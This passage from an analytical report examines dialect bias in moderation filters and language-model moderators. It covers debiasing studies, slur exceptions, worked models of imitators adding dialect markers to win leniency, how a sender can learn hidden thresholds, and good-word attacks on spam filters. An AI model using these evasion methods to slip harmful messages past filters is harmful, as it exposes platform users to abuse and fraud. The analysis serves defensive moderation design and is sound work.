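With the larger collection, false positives fell by 2.2 to 3.2 points, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. With the smaller collection, false positives rose. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets toxic, which left only 49 test tweets on which the method could improve. That makes the results on that collection unreliable, but it doesn't explain why false positives also rose slightly on Blodgett's much larger sample. A more likely reason is that a classifier can't learn what harmless AAE looks like from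 a collection that contains almost none.

The training also hid dialect only partly. The adversary's accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on one collection and 2 to 5 on the other. When Xia and colleagues continued training past six to eight rounds, the filter's accuracy at detecting abuse dropped sharply. Some words signal both AAE and abuse in these collections, so an encoder that discards the dialect signal also loses part of the abuse signal.

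In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, a report posted online in 2025, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, a larger language model already trained on a great deal of text. They also tried gradient negation, which trains all three parts at once and reverses the adversary's corrections before they reach the encoder. Both of their training sets, drawn from the larger Twitter collection, had equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets. One kept the original proportions of labels, with far more of the AAE tweets labeled abusive, while the other gave both dialects the same proportions. The table shows the error rates on AAE tweets.

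| Training set and method | Wrongly called normal | Wrongly called abusive | Wrongly called hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions, ordinary training | 2.9% | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| Original proportions, Xia's method | 4.5% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Original proportions, gradient negation | 2.9% | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Matched proportions, ordinary training | 3.4% | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| Matched proportions, Xia's method | 1.7% | 8.6% | 4.4% |
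| Matched proportions, gradient negation | 1.8% | 8.6% | 3.4% |

With the original proportions, Xia's method made the model wrongly label more AAE tweets as normal, which left AAE speakers less protected, and it hardly reduced the false "abusive" labels. With matched proportions, the model wrongly labeled fewer AAE tweets as normal or abusive but more as hateful, so a platform that removes both abusive and hateful tweets would have wrongly removed almost as many AAE tweets as before. When Iftimie and Zinn merged the abusive and hateful labels, the share of harmless AAE tweets flagged went from 6.2% to 6.5% with Xia's method and to 6.1% with gradient negation.

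In the matched four-label test, a filter with ordinary training recognised normal tweets as normal about 20 points less often in AAE than in white-aligned English. The two methods narrowed this gap to between 13 and 15 points, partly by wrongly flagging more normal tweets in white-aligned English.

Iftimie and Zinn then read tweets whose verdict had changed. The harmless tweets that were newly flagged included AAE tweets, political opinions and advertisements, most of which looked like normal text. Several of the AAE tweets counted as newly caught abuse contained a slur that did not appear abusive in context. Iftimie and Zinn's notes cover only newly flagged tweets, and for abuse that passed they give the error rates above, in which "wrongly called normal" can also include spam. The two tweets in Halevy and colleagues' error analysis are therefore the clearer examples of abuse newly let through,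 though they come from a different kind of allowance.

### Correcting the training data

If annotators labelled harmless AAE as toxic, an operator can change the filter's training data, but switching to another dataset may not help. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five datasets and found that every classifier flagged AAE tweets as abusive at higher rates.

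In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several remedies on 86,000 tweets from the larger Twitter collection. For one remedy, a form of debiased training, they trained a small model whose only input was a tweet's dialect probabilities, and combined it with the main classifier during training. The small model accounted for whatever dialect alone could predict, which was meant to leave the main classifier to learn the rest. They then discarded the small model.

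The other existing remedies filtered the data down to a third of its size. AFLite removes tweets that very simple classifiers get right, on the theory that such tweets can be classified with shortcuts like "AAE means toxic". DataMaps tracks a classifier's confidence in the correct label during training and sorts tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard.

Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3, a 2020 language model, translate every AAE tweet labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original tweet harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

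The table shows each method's false positive rate on AAE tweets. The last column is the share of tweets flagged for African American authors divided by the share flagged for white authors, measured on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Training data or method | False positives on AAE | Ratio by authors' race |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 1.74 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 1.67 |
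| Random third | 16.7% | 1.60 |
| AFLite third | 16.8% | 1.59 |
| Ambiguous third | 16.0% | 1.80 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 1.84 |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 1.94 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 1.53 |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that existing debiasing methods were limited. Debiased training lowered the AAE rate by less than one point. Keeping only the hard tweets lowered it by three points, but the gap between Black and white authors grew. Relabelling did best on both measures, though it changed only 12% of the toxic labels on AAE tweets and left a large gap. The test labels probably contain the same annotation errors, so these rates are approximate.

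Relabelling can introduce errors of its own. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average. If that held for all 954, about 150 changes were wrong. Every change was from toxic to harmless, so a rewrite that softened an insult could turn real abuse into an example of harmless AAE. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 rewrites in real systems and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

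They also tested remedies for particular words. A version of debiased training that reduced the influence of slurs, swear words and identity terms cut the false positive rate on tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 44.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. The original classifier flagged 86% of harmless tweets containing possibly offensive identity terms, which include reclaimed slurs. Most of the remedies left that figure unchanged, although the test contained few such tweets. A platform that wants to permit these harmless uses may have to write an explicit exception.

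### Exceptions for listed words

Word lists are the oldest form of moderation, and an operator can make allowance for dialect by taking a word off the list or by permitting it in certain contexts. Once a word is off the list, anyone can use it without triggering the filter, while a contextual exception requires some evidence of how the writer means it.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has both a list of designated slurs and such an exception. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that Meta permits slurs used self-referentially or in an empowering way if the user's intent is clear. The Board described five posts from five countries that should have qualified, including a podcast interview with a drag queen, an affectionate comment in Ecuador, and a Hindi video about a nineteenth-century Dalit revolutionary. Meta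 removed all five and restored them only after the Board asked about them.

These cases prove that the exception sometimes fails. But they involve only five posts, one of them in English, which users appealed and the Board selected, so they can't show how often the exception fails or how many posts it protects. The Board has asked Meta to publish accuracy figures comparable across languages, but by June 2026 Meta had not shared any.

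*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which tested language models as hate speech classifiers, gives a rough idea of how much an exception for reclaimed slurs could help. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. Eight of its thirteen false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. An exception that worked perfectly on those eight would have reduced the rate to about 4%, close to the rates for the other groups. The test statements may contain reclaimed slurs more often than ordinary messages do, so the effect on a real platform could be smaller.

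Whether a slur is being reclaimed often depends on who is speaking. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examined whether members of the relevant communities would flag posts containing slurs as hate speech if the author did or did not belong to the community. The author's membership affected their judgments more for some slurs than for others, and they had no single rule that a platform could copy. Perspective gave each post the same score in both cases because it receives only the text.

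A filter that can't verify membership has to look for signs of it in the post, such as first-person wording, a friendly tone, or a statement that the writer belongs to the group. Meta mentioned first-person language alongside the slur when it explained why it restored a post about a rap battle. Such signs are reasonable evidence when nobody is trying to mislead the filter, but an outsider who wants the exception can include them too.

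Taking a word off the list has its own problem, because a word's meaning can change faster than the list. In a case from Kenya, the Board describes how automation removed a comment for containing a designated slur and added a strike to the user's account. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025, after the Board questioned whether it belonged there, and later restored the comment. The Board thought the word might have qualified as a slur around Kenya's 2022 elections, but that its use had since changed. A word can also become more hostile after it is taken off the list, when the filter no longer checks for it.

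### Instructions to a language-model moderator

If the moderator is built on a language model, the operator can write the allowance as a sentence in the policy. For example, the operator might instruct the model to consider whether the writer is using AAE, or to take account of an identity the writer has stated. The model itself then has to judge what the message reveals about its writer.

Chance and Chang tested how well models follow such an instruction for reclaimed slurs by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to several models' prompts. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model moved closer to the community members' labels. Llama 3 and WildChat moved further away, because more of their changed verdicts were wrong than right. Two other moderation models, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, could not be steered this way, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

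Even the improvements were modest. A rule that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Of the systems tested, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that rule, and only with the definitions in their prompts.

The models' written explanations are also poor evidence that they applied the definitions. After Chance and Chang added the definitions to the prompt, explanations for both kinds of verdict began to use the definitions' wording. The term "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of derogatory verdicts. An operator who checks those explanations will find many references to the exception, whether or not it changed the decision.

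A stated identity and a dialect can also affect a model in opposite ways. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two chatbots 2,219 text-completion prompts on sensitive subjects. The chatbots refused more often when the user's introduction stated that he was Black, but almost never refused when the instruction was in AAE or Singaporean English with no stated identity. So a moderator told to consider "the speaker's background" could react quite differently depending on whether the speaker states that background or only writes in a dialect.

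That experiment measured chatbots' refusals to answer, not how filters classify messages. Haq and Saldías also used a single synthetic instruction for each dialect, checked against linguistic descriptions but not written by native speakers, so the effect may be partly due to the wording of those instructions. Synthetic dialect is still a relevant test for imitation, because a short instruction written by outsiders was enough to change the chatbots' behaviour.

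### Milder treatment after a flag

An operator can leave the scores and thresholds as they are and change what happens after a message is flagged. This makes each false positive less harmful, though just as many occur. For example, it might send a flagged dialect message to a human reviewer instead of removing it, let the writer revise it, or not add a strike to the account.

Suppose a filter flags 6% of harmless AAE messages and 2% of harmless messages in standard English. If reviewers check the flagged AAE messages and wrongly uphold one in three flags on harmless ones, the platform removes 2% of harmless messages in each dialect. Reviewers will also make mistakes about harmful messages. If the filter catches 90% of harmful AAE messages and reviewers wrongly clear one in ten of those, the platform removes only 81%. These numbers are invented, and a limited search found no measurements of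 how much milder treatment improves fairness in practice.

The result depends heavily on the reviewers. The Oversight Board considered a post about reclaiming Arabic words that fell under Meta's exception from the start. Meta removed the post, restored it, removed it again after another user reported it, and restored it after a further internal review. Telling reviewers about the writer's background might help, as it did when Sap and colleagues gave annotators a tweet's likely dialect. But Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) warn in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that the same information can trigger annotators' prejudice against the writer.

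The Board has recommended that Meta let users state in an appeal that their post falls under an exception, and give those appeals priority for human review. Meta has introduced a way to add context to an appeal and was still assessing the priority rule when the Board reported on it in 2026. Under such a rule, anyone could claim an exception to reach a reviewer sooner. Reviewers can reject false claims, but checking them leaves less time for real ones.

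Another recommendation would let users fix a post that may break the hateful conduct rules before they publish it. Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* lists this as a change the company is implementing fully. The warning spares an honest writer a removal, and it doesn't require a guess about dialect if everyone gets it. But it also immediately shows someone testing ways to disguise a post which wording the filter flags.

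If a message stays visible while it waits for review, an imitator gains at least the waiting time, which may be enough for a scam that needs only a few hours. If the platform hides the message until a reviewer has seen it, the imitator gains less, but harmless speakers have to wait.

### Which allowances a sender can switch on

A separate threshold, a contextual exception and an instruction to consider the speaker all rely on dialect cues in the text. A sender can add these cues to trigger the allowance without changing the harmful part of the message. How much the sender gains depends on the size of the allowance and on whether the added words themselves raise the harm score.

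Hiding dialect and correcting labels are instead meant to ensure that adding dialect markers to a message doesn't change its score. If they work, an imitator avoids the penalty that a biased filter imposes on dialect, but does no better than someone who sends the same harmful message in standard English.

A switch can still appear if the training overcorrects. Suppose 30% of the standard English messages in a collection are toxic. The collection also has 1,000 AAE messages, of which 300 are toxic but annotators have labelled 500 as toxic. Correcting the 200 wrong labels brings the AAE rate to 30% too, so dialect alone no longer helps predict toxicity. Changing 300 labels brings the rate down to 20%. A filter trained on that data can learn to treat dialect as a sign that a message is harmless, multiplying the odds of toxicity by about 0.58. Anyone can then lower a message's score by adding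 dialect markers.

The published training methods seem to make too little allowance for dialect. After Zhou and colleagues' relabelling, the correlation between AAE and toxic labels was still 0.35, down from 0.41. In one test, Xia's method made Iftimie and Zinn's model mistakenly pass more AAE tweets as normal, but the error rate was still lower for AAE than for white-aligned tweets (4.5% against 9.6%). These figures are averages over tweets that weren't written to get past a filter, so they don't rule out that particular words could lower a harmful message's score.

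| Allowance | What earns the leniency | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for dialect messages | Words that raise the dialect detector's estimate | The sender |
| Training that hides dialect | Nothing in the message, unless training overcorrects | The operator, through the training method and dialect labels |
| Relabelled or filtered training data | Nothing in the message, unless training overcorrects | The operator and the people or programs that label the data |
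| Exceptions for listed words | The word itself, or wording that suggests in-group or friendly use | The operator chooses the words; the sender writes the context |
| Instructions to a language-model moderator | Dialect or a stated identity, as the model interprets it | The sender |
| Milder treatment after a flag | Dialect or a claimed exception, unless everyone gets the same treatment | The sender can influence who gets it; a reviewer, if there is one, makes the final decision |

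## Calculating what an imitator gains

An operator can use a small model with invented numbers to calculate how much imitators gain when their dialect markers trigger an allowance but also raise the harm score.

### A filter that penalises dialect

Suppose harm scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. In the standard variety, harmless messages score 0 on average and harmful ones 3. Dialect adds 1 to both averages, so harmless dialect messages average 1 and harmful ones 4. The operator flags any message that scores above 2.

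If a type of message has an average score of μ, the share that scores below a threshold t is Φ(t − μ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table gives the error rates for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Standard: harmless flagged | Standard: harmful missed | Dialect: harmless flagged | Dialect: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for everyone | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
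| 3 for dialect, 2 for standard | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 for everyone | 0.1% | 50.0% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

With a single threshold of 2, the filter flags harmless messages seven times as often in dialect as in the standard variety. Raising the threshold to 3 for dialect cancels the penalty exactly and satisfies equalised odds, as long as everyone who gets the higher threshold really writes in the dialect.

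### Added evasion

An imitator starts with a harmful message in the standard variety, which scores 3 on average, and adds enough markers to convince the dialect detector. Let δ be the amount by which the allowance raises the threshold, and m the amount by which the markers raise the harm score. The imitator's evasion rate is

$$E = \Phi\big((t + \delta) - (\mu + m)\big) = \Phi(\delta - m - 1)$$

with t = 2 and μ = 3. Only the difference between δ and m matters.

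Added evasion measures the damage an allowance does. It is the best evasion rate an attacker can reach with the allowance, minus the best rate without it. Without the allowance, the attacker here does best by leaving out the dialect markers, and gets through 15.9% of the time.

| What the markers add to the harm score | Imitator's evasion rate | Added evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0 points |
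| 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 34.1 points |

If the markers add more than 1 to a message's score, imitation makes a flag more likely, so a sensible attacker won't imitate the dialect and added evasion is zero. Added evasion is also low if an attacker can already use other disguises to lower the score by 3, because such messages get past the original filter 97.7% of the time and the allowance adds at most 2.1 percentage points. A low figure for added evasion can therefore mean that the allowance is safe or that the filter was already easy to beat.

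When the detector rejects an attempt, the lower threshold still applies, and the markers may have raised the score. If they add 0.5 to the score, a rejected attempt gets through only 6.7% of the time, so imitation helps only when the detector accepts more than about 38% of attempts. If they add nothing, a rejected attempt leaves the imitator no worse off, and any acceptance rate above zero makes imitation worthwhile.

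An imitator has some control over m. The dialect penalty of 1 is an average over everything that real speakers write, including words that score badly. An imitator needs only enough markers to change the detector's output, and can favour those that barely affect the harm score. The average penalty for real speakers is therefore a poor guide to an imitator's penalty.

Kim and colleagues' dialect rewrites of harmful prompts come close to measuring m for the prompt filter NSFW-T. An allowance that cancelled the rise in scores for harmless AAE prompts would have given a harmful AAE rewrite a net advantage of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Chicano English, where scores rose much more for harmless prompts than for harmful ones, the advantage would have been 0.18. A language model wrote these versions, and they weren't designed to get past the filter, so someone who chose the dialect markers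 deliberately might do better.

The Chicano English pattern makes a filter less accurate even without imitators. If dialect in the worked example added 1 to the scores of harmless messages but only 0.2 to those of harmful ones, a dialect threshold of 3 would still reduce false positives to 2.3%, but it would let through 42.1% of harmful dialect messages. No dialect threshold could match both of the standard variety's error rates.

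### Raising the threshold for everyone

An operator could avoid dialect detection by raising the threshold to 3 for all messages. Harmless dialect speakers would get the same relief as before, but half of all harmful messages in the standard variety would get through without imitation. That is as bad as the worst case in the table above, and it includes senders who would never have tried to imitate a dialect. The rule would also fail both conditions of equalised odds.

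Meta similarly raised its thresholds for automated removal in early 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* lists this among several changes, including switching off error-prone systems and adding layers of review. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% by the next quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*.

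Those figures, which seem to show a large benefit with almost no downside, can't isolate the effect of the thresholds because Meta made the other changes at the same time. A platform that removes less will also make fewer wrongful removals, even if its filters are no more accurate. More recent figures don't resolve this. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports stable prevalence for most kinds of violation between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. It attributes a rise in violent and graphic content to real-world events, and a fall in adult nudity on Facebook to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

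### Subtracting the penalty from the score

The operator could instead keep the threshold at 2 and subtract the dialect penalty from the harm score. If the filter subtracts a flat 1 whenever the detector detects dialect, the result is the same as raising the threshold to 3, since a score minus 1 exceeds 2 exactly when the score exceeds 3.

The result is different if the filter subtracts what the markers in each message actually add to its score. If a speaker's dialect adds 1, the filter subtracts 1. If an imitator's markers add 0.5, it subtracts 0.5, and if they add nothing, it subtracts nothing. Each message ends up with the score it would have had in the standard variety, so evasion stays at 15.9% and added evasion is zero.

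This protection depends on accurate estimates for individual markers. Suppose the filter subtracts 0.3 for a marker that adds only 0.1. Each use then lowers the adjusted score by 0.2. With five uses the imitator's evasion rate reaches 50%, and with ten it reaches 84%, higher than a threshold of 3 would allow. A cap of 1 on the total subtraction would restore the 50% limit. In a neural network, a marker's effect may also depend on the words around it, so a fixed credit will sometimes be wrong even if it is right on average.

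### Weighing wrongful flags against misses

An allowance that helps imitators may still be worth having. Suppose the filter receives 100,000 harmless dialect messages, 1,000 harmful dialect messages from real speakers, and 2,000 harmful messages from imitators whose dialect markers add nothing to the score. The operator raises the dialect threshold from 2 to 3.

| Messages | Number | Errors before | Errors after | Change |
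|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialect | 100,000 | 15,866 flagged | 2,275 flagged | 13,591 fewer |
| Harmful dialect | 1,000 | 23 missed | 159 missed | 136 more |
| Harmful, from imitators | 2,000 | 317 missed | 1,000 missed | 683 more |

The allowance prevents about 13,600 wrongful flags and lets through about 820 more harmful messages. By this ratio, it does more good than harm unless missing one harmful message is worse than about 17 wrongful flags.

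That result is sensitive to how many imitators there are and how much they lose by using their markers. The next table gives the break-even point under other assumptions, with the numbers of real dialect messages unchanged.

| Imitators' messages | Markers add 1 | Markers add 0.5 | Markers add 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 31 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

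The number of imitators doesn't matter if the dialect markers add as much penalty as the allowance removes, because imitators then gain nothing. If the markers add no penalty, ten times as many imitators make the allowance far harder to justify.

The figure of 17 is an average for the whole allowance, and the first half has a better trade-off than the second. Raising the dialect threshold only to 2.5 prevents about 9,200 wrongful flags and adds 344 misses, so it breaks even if a miss is 27 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Going from 2.5 to 3 prevents another 4,400 wrongful flags but adds 475 more misses, which breaks even at 9. For an operator who thinks a miss is 12 times as bad as a wrongful flag, the full allowance is better than none, and half of it is better still. Half the allowance doesn't equalise the odds, however, since the filter would still flag 6.7% of harmless dialect messages.

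In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked social media users to rate a fictional platform's decisions about 40 tweets, half of them hateful. On the study's main scale, a missed hateful tweet scored −28.08 and a wrongful flag −16.69, a ratio of about 1.7. A second scale gave a ratio of about 1.2. The paper's discussion says that wrongful flags upset people more, the reverse of what its table shows, but the ratio is far below 17 in either case.

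Participants also rated correct decisions positively, so a fuller comparison includes those ratings. Flagging a harmless tweet instead of letting it through lowers the rating by 53 points, from 36.32 to −16.69. Missing a hateful tweet instead of catching it lowers the rating by 46 points, from 18.15 to −28.08. By this measure, a miss is slightly less bad than a wrongful flag. But only 68 people used each scale, and they were rating hate speech in general rather than scams or messages in a dialect.

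Early spam researchers put even more weight on wrongful flags. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* describes experiments that treated one blocked legitimate message as equal to 999 missed spams, and suggests a weight of 9 where the sender can resend the message. With a weight of λ, the filter should flag a message only when its probability of being spam exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.999 for a weight of 999 and 0.9 for a weight of 9. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* found a word-counting filter useful at 9 but not viable at 999, the weight for a system that deletes blocked messages. The allowance in the example is easily justified at either weight.

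These weights suit annoying spam and offensive posts better than fraud or threats. A single successful scam can cost the victim their savings, and an operator might reasonably consider that worse than hundreds of messages waiting a day for review. An operator could therefore justify a dialect allowance for insults while refusing one for payment fraud.

The current threshold is a check on the ratio the operator claims to use. Suppose there are 100 harmless messages for every harmful one in each variety. Among standard messages that score exactly 2, about 22 are harmless for each harmful one, so flagging them makes sense only if a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Among dialect messages that score exactly 2, about 450 are harmless for each harmful one. An operator who is satisfied with a threshold of 2 for both groups is in effect treating a wrongful flag on a dialect speaker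 as about a twentieth as important as one on anyone else. If the operator applies the ratio of 22 to both groups, the full allowance in the example fails (17), but the half allowance passes (27).

### Strategic classification

The number of imitators is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on the allowance. Strategic classification is the study of people who change their features to get a better decision from a classifier. In its models, the operator usually chooses a rule first, and people then decide whether changing their features is worth it.

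*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to posts. Each user in the model wants to push a post towards a popular but harmful trend, but editing it reduces the user's utility by an amount that grows with the square of the edit's size. If the filter would flag the user's preferred version, the user may stop at the nearest version that passes. The model therefore predicts that many posts will collect just inside the filter's boundary.

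Ahmadi and colleagues count it as beneficial when a user edits a post that would have been flagged so that it complies. That makes sense if the edit removes the harm, but an imitator's message is just as harmful after dialect markers are added. In the terms of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), rewriting an insult as a civil objection is improvement, while disguising the insult is manipulation. They find that a decision-maker who expects both responses sets stricter thresholds. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple model of test scores, in which an easier threshold can only hurt the decision-maker. A dialect allowance loosens the threshold, whereas this research usually recommends tightening it to counter gaming.

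### When gaming makes a fair rule less fair

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, asked whether gaming can undo a correction for fairness. In their model a person has features x, belongs to a group, and is either qualified or not. The classifier f gives 1 to people it selects and 0 to the rest. A person who changes x to x′ pays a cost c and gains

$$u(x, x') = f(x') - f(x) - c(x, x')$$

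Someone the classifier already selects has no reason to change anything. Everyone else games the rule if they can get selected at a cost of no more than 1. Gaming doesn't change whether they are qualified.

In the simplest version there is one feature and one threshold for everybody. Estornell and colleagues compare the most accurate threshold, θ_C, with a threshold θ_F that gives up some accuracy to narrow the gap between groups. The gap can be in the share of people selected, the share of qualified people selected, or the share of unqualified people selected. Their Theorem 1 says that, under some conditions on the data, there is a range of gaming budgets for which the fair rule becomes less fair than the accurate one if and only if

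$$\theta_C < \theta_F$$

The reversal happens only when the fair rule is stricter. A stricter rule narrows the gap by rejecting borderline members of the advantaged group, who are best placed to regain acceptance by gaming the classifier. Reversals were common in experiments with data on law students and on crime in US communities, but rare in data on reoffending when the classifier used several features.

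To apply the theorem to a filter, let "selected" mean "let through" and "qualified" mean "harmless". A stricter rule then has a lower harm threshold, and an allowance makes the rule more lenient. The theorem appears to predict no reversal.

The worked example doesn't meet every condition of the theorem, but a direct calculation with one shared threshold gives the same pattern. A threshold of 2 is the most accurate if all four kinds of message are equally common. The operator has to raise the threshold to narrow the gap in false positives. At 3, the gap falls from 13.6 points to 2.1, and it stays smaller than at 2 however far senders can lower their scores.

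To narrow the gap in evasion rates, the operator has to lower the threshold instead. Lowering it to 1 also cuts that gap from 13.6 points to 2.1. But if senders can lower their scores by 3, the gap is 34.1 points at the new threshold, compared with 13.6 at the original one. The new threshold produces the larger gap once senders can lower their scores by more than 2. Whether a single-threshold fairness correction is vulnerable to this effect therefore depends on which of the two error rates in equalised odds the operator is trying to equalise.

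The favourable result for leniency concerns the gap between groups, not the amount of harm that gets through. Another theorem in the same paper shows that a stricter fair rule becomes more accurate than the baseline when there is enough gaming, while a lenient rule gets no such benefit. The larger problem is that Estornell and colleagues assume that nobody can lie about their group and that the classifier doesn't use group membership to decide. A separate dialect threshold breaks both assumptions, because the filter chooses the threshold by group and infers the group from text that the sender writes.

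Later models also assume that people can't lie about their group. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, let groups have different costs of gaming but state that people can't change their group. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh allow separate thresholds for different groups, but their decision-maker knows each person's group. None of these results shows that an allowance triggered by inferred dialect is safe.

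False membership also distorts the operator's measurements. In the worked example, the detector labels 3,000 harmful messages as dialect, of which 2,000 come from imitators. The filter misses 159 of the real speakers' messages and 1,000 of the imitators', so the measured evasion rate for dialect is 39%, even though the rate for real speakers is 15.9%. An operator who sees only detected dialect would conclude that the allowance was much too large. To bring the measured rate back to 15.9%, the operator would have to cut the dialect threshold to about 2.2. The filter would then again flag 11% of harmless dialect messages, and real speakers would lose most of the allowance.

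*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) allows for false group labels, but only in training data. An adversary can change the recorded group of any fraction η of the examples, and under certain conditions the method still learns a classifier whose accuracy is within 2η of the best fair classifier's. In the worked example, imitators send about 2% of the messages that look like dialect, so the loss would be no more than 4 percentage points if these were training examples. The guarantee doesn't cover senders who choose a group for each new message once the filter is running. Overall accuracy would also understate the damage, because that 2% makes up two thirds of the harmful messages.

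### Published and hidden thresholds

An imitator can exploit an allowance only after learning or guessing that it exists, so an operator may want to keep it secret. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (2016) gives the basic argument for secrecy, that publishing a rule can invite gaming. Legal duties to explain decisions may limit how much an operator can hide.

Secrecy can also make a classifier worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error of a hidden rule over a published one, when the operator has designed the rule to withstand gaming. It identifies conditions under which that price is positive and publishing the rule is better. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) offers the explanation that hiding random choices helps against an adversary whose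 interests are entirely opposed to the operator's, but openness can help when their interests partly align. A filter has to handle both harmless dialect speakers, who want it to work, and imitators, who don't.

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, compare publishing group-specific thresholds with hiding them. They argue that publishing the thresholds invites members of the advantaged group to game them, which can widen the gap between groups. They cite Estornell and colleagues, whose theorem predicts a reversal only when the fair rule is stricter. If the thresholds are hidden, people aim for a common threshold that doesn't apply to them. Lv and colleagues prove that, in their model, fewer qualified people then get through and everyone spends more effort.

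A dialect speaker with a harmless message that scores 2.5 can send it unchanged under a published dialect threshold of 3. If the threshold is hidden, the speaker may assume that the limit is still 2 and rewrite the message in standard English, getting no benefit from the allowance.

Lv and colleagues propose a compromise in which the operator publishes a list of fairness rules it might be using but not which one it has chosen. People guess the rule and revise their guess after each decision. In tests with a linear classifier on credit, income, diabetes and simulated fraud data, the compromise produced smaller gaps between groups than full publication, and let through at least as many qualified people in most comparisons.

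The protection probably weakens with time. Lv and colleagues also prove that people who keep seeing decisions become almost certain which rule is in force, as long as the candidate rules lead to distinguishable decisions. In their experiments, the gap in acceptance rates grew between the fifth round and the fortieth at every learning speed they tested, rising from 0.170 to 0.188 for the slowest learners in that comparison. Their model treats each person's group as fixed, so it provides little evidence about someone who learns the rule and then claims to belong to the group that benefits from it.

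The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long a dialect threshold would stay hidden in the worked example. Messages with free markers get through 50% of the time if the allowance exists and 15.9% of the time if it doesn't. An imitator who starts out undecided and can see which messages arrive would need about 15 messages, on average, to reach odds of 99 to 1 that the allowance is real, and a bulk sender could send that many in minutes.

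Senders learn a filter's rule more slowly if it hides their messages without telling them. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, ran two trials with 100,000 users each on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. In the larger intervention, silent filtering cut views of offensive posts by 95% but had no significant effect on what people posted. The trials varied what users saw, not whether the filter hid their own posts, so they don't test how authors adapt. A Facebook study they cite is more relevant. People became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one and notified them, but not after it quietly filtered one. Silent filtering may therefore keep casual senders from learning the rule, though a determined imitator can check from another account whether a message has appeared. It also leaves harmless speakers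 unaware of mistakes they could otherwise appeal.

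## Documented evasion tactics and imitated dialect

The imitator in the worked example knows about a dialect allowance and writes to trigger it, but most documented attackers have used other methods. Some benefit from a coverage gap because they write in a language or script that the filter handles badly. Many more exploit weaknesses that text classifiers have with or without a dialect allowance. The oldest measurements of those weaknesses come from spam.

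### Innocent words in spam

When a filter adds up evidence from individual words, a spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words that count in the message's favour. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many such words a spammer needs. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users.

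One was a naive Bayes filter, which works much like Graham's but uses every word instead of the fifteen most telling ones. It flags a message if

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

exceeds a threshold, where X_i records whether word i is in the message. A word that is more common in legitimate mail adds a negative number to the sum, so enough of these words will bring almost any spam below the threshold. The other was a maximum entropy filter. It also adds up a weight for each word, but training picks the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. It missed 31% fewer spams than the naive Bayes filter.

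A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words will help. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. Common English words helped, but Lowd and Meek estimated that a typical blocked spam would need roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. The table gives the estimated number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages the spammer must first send in brackets.

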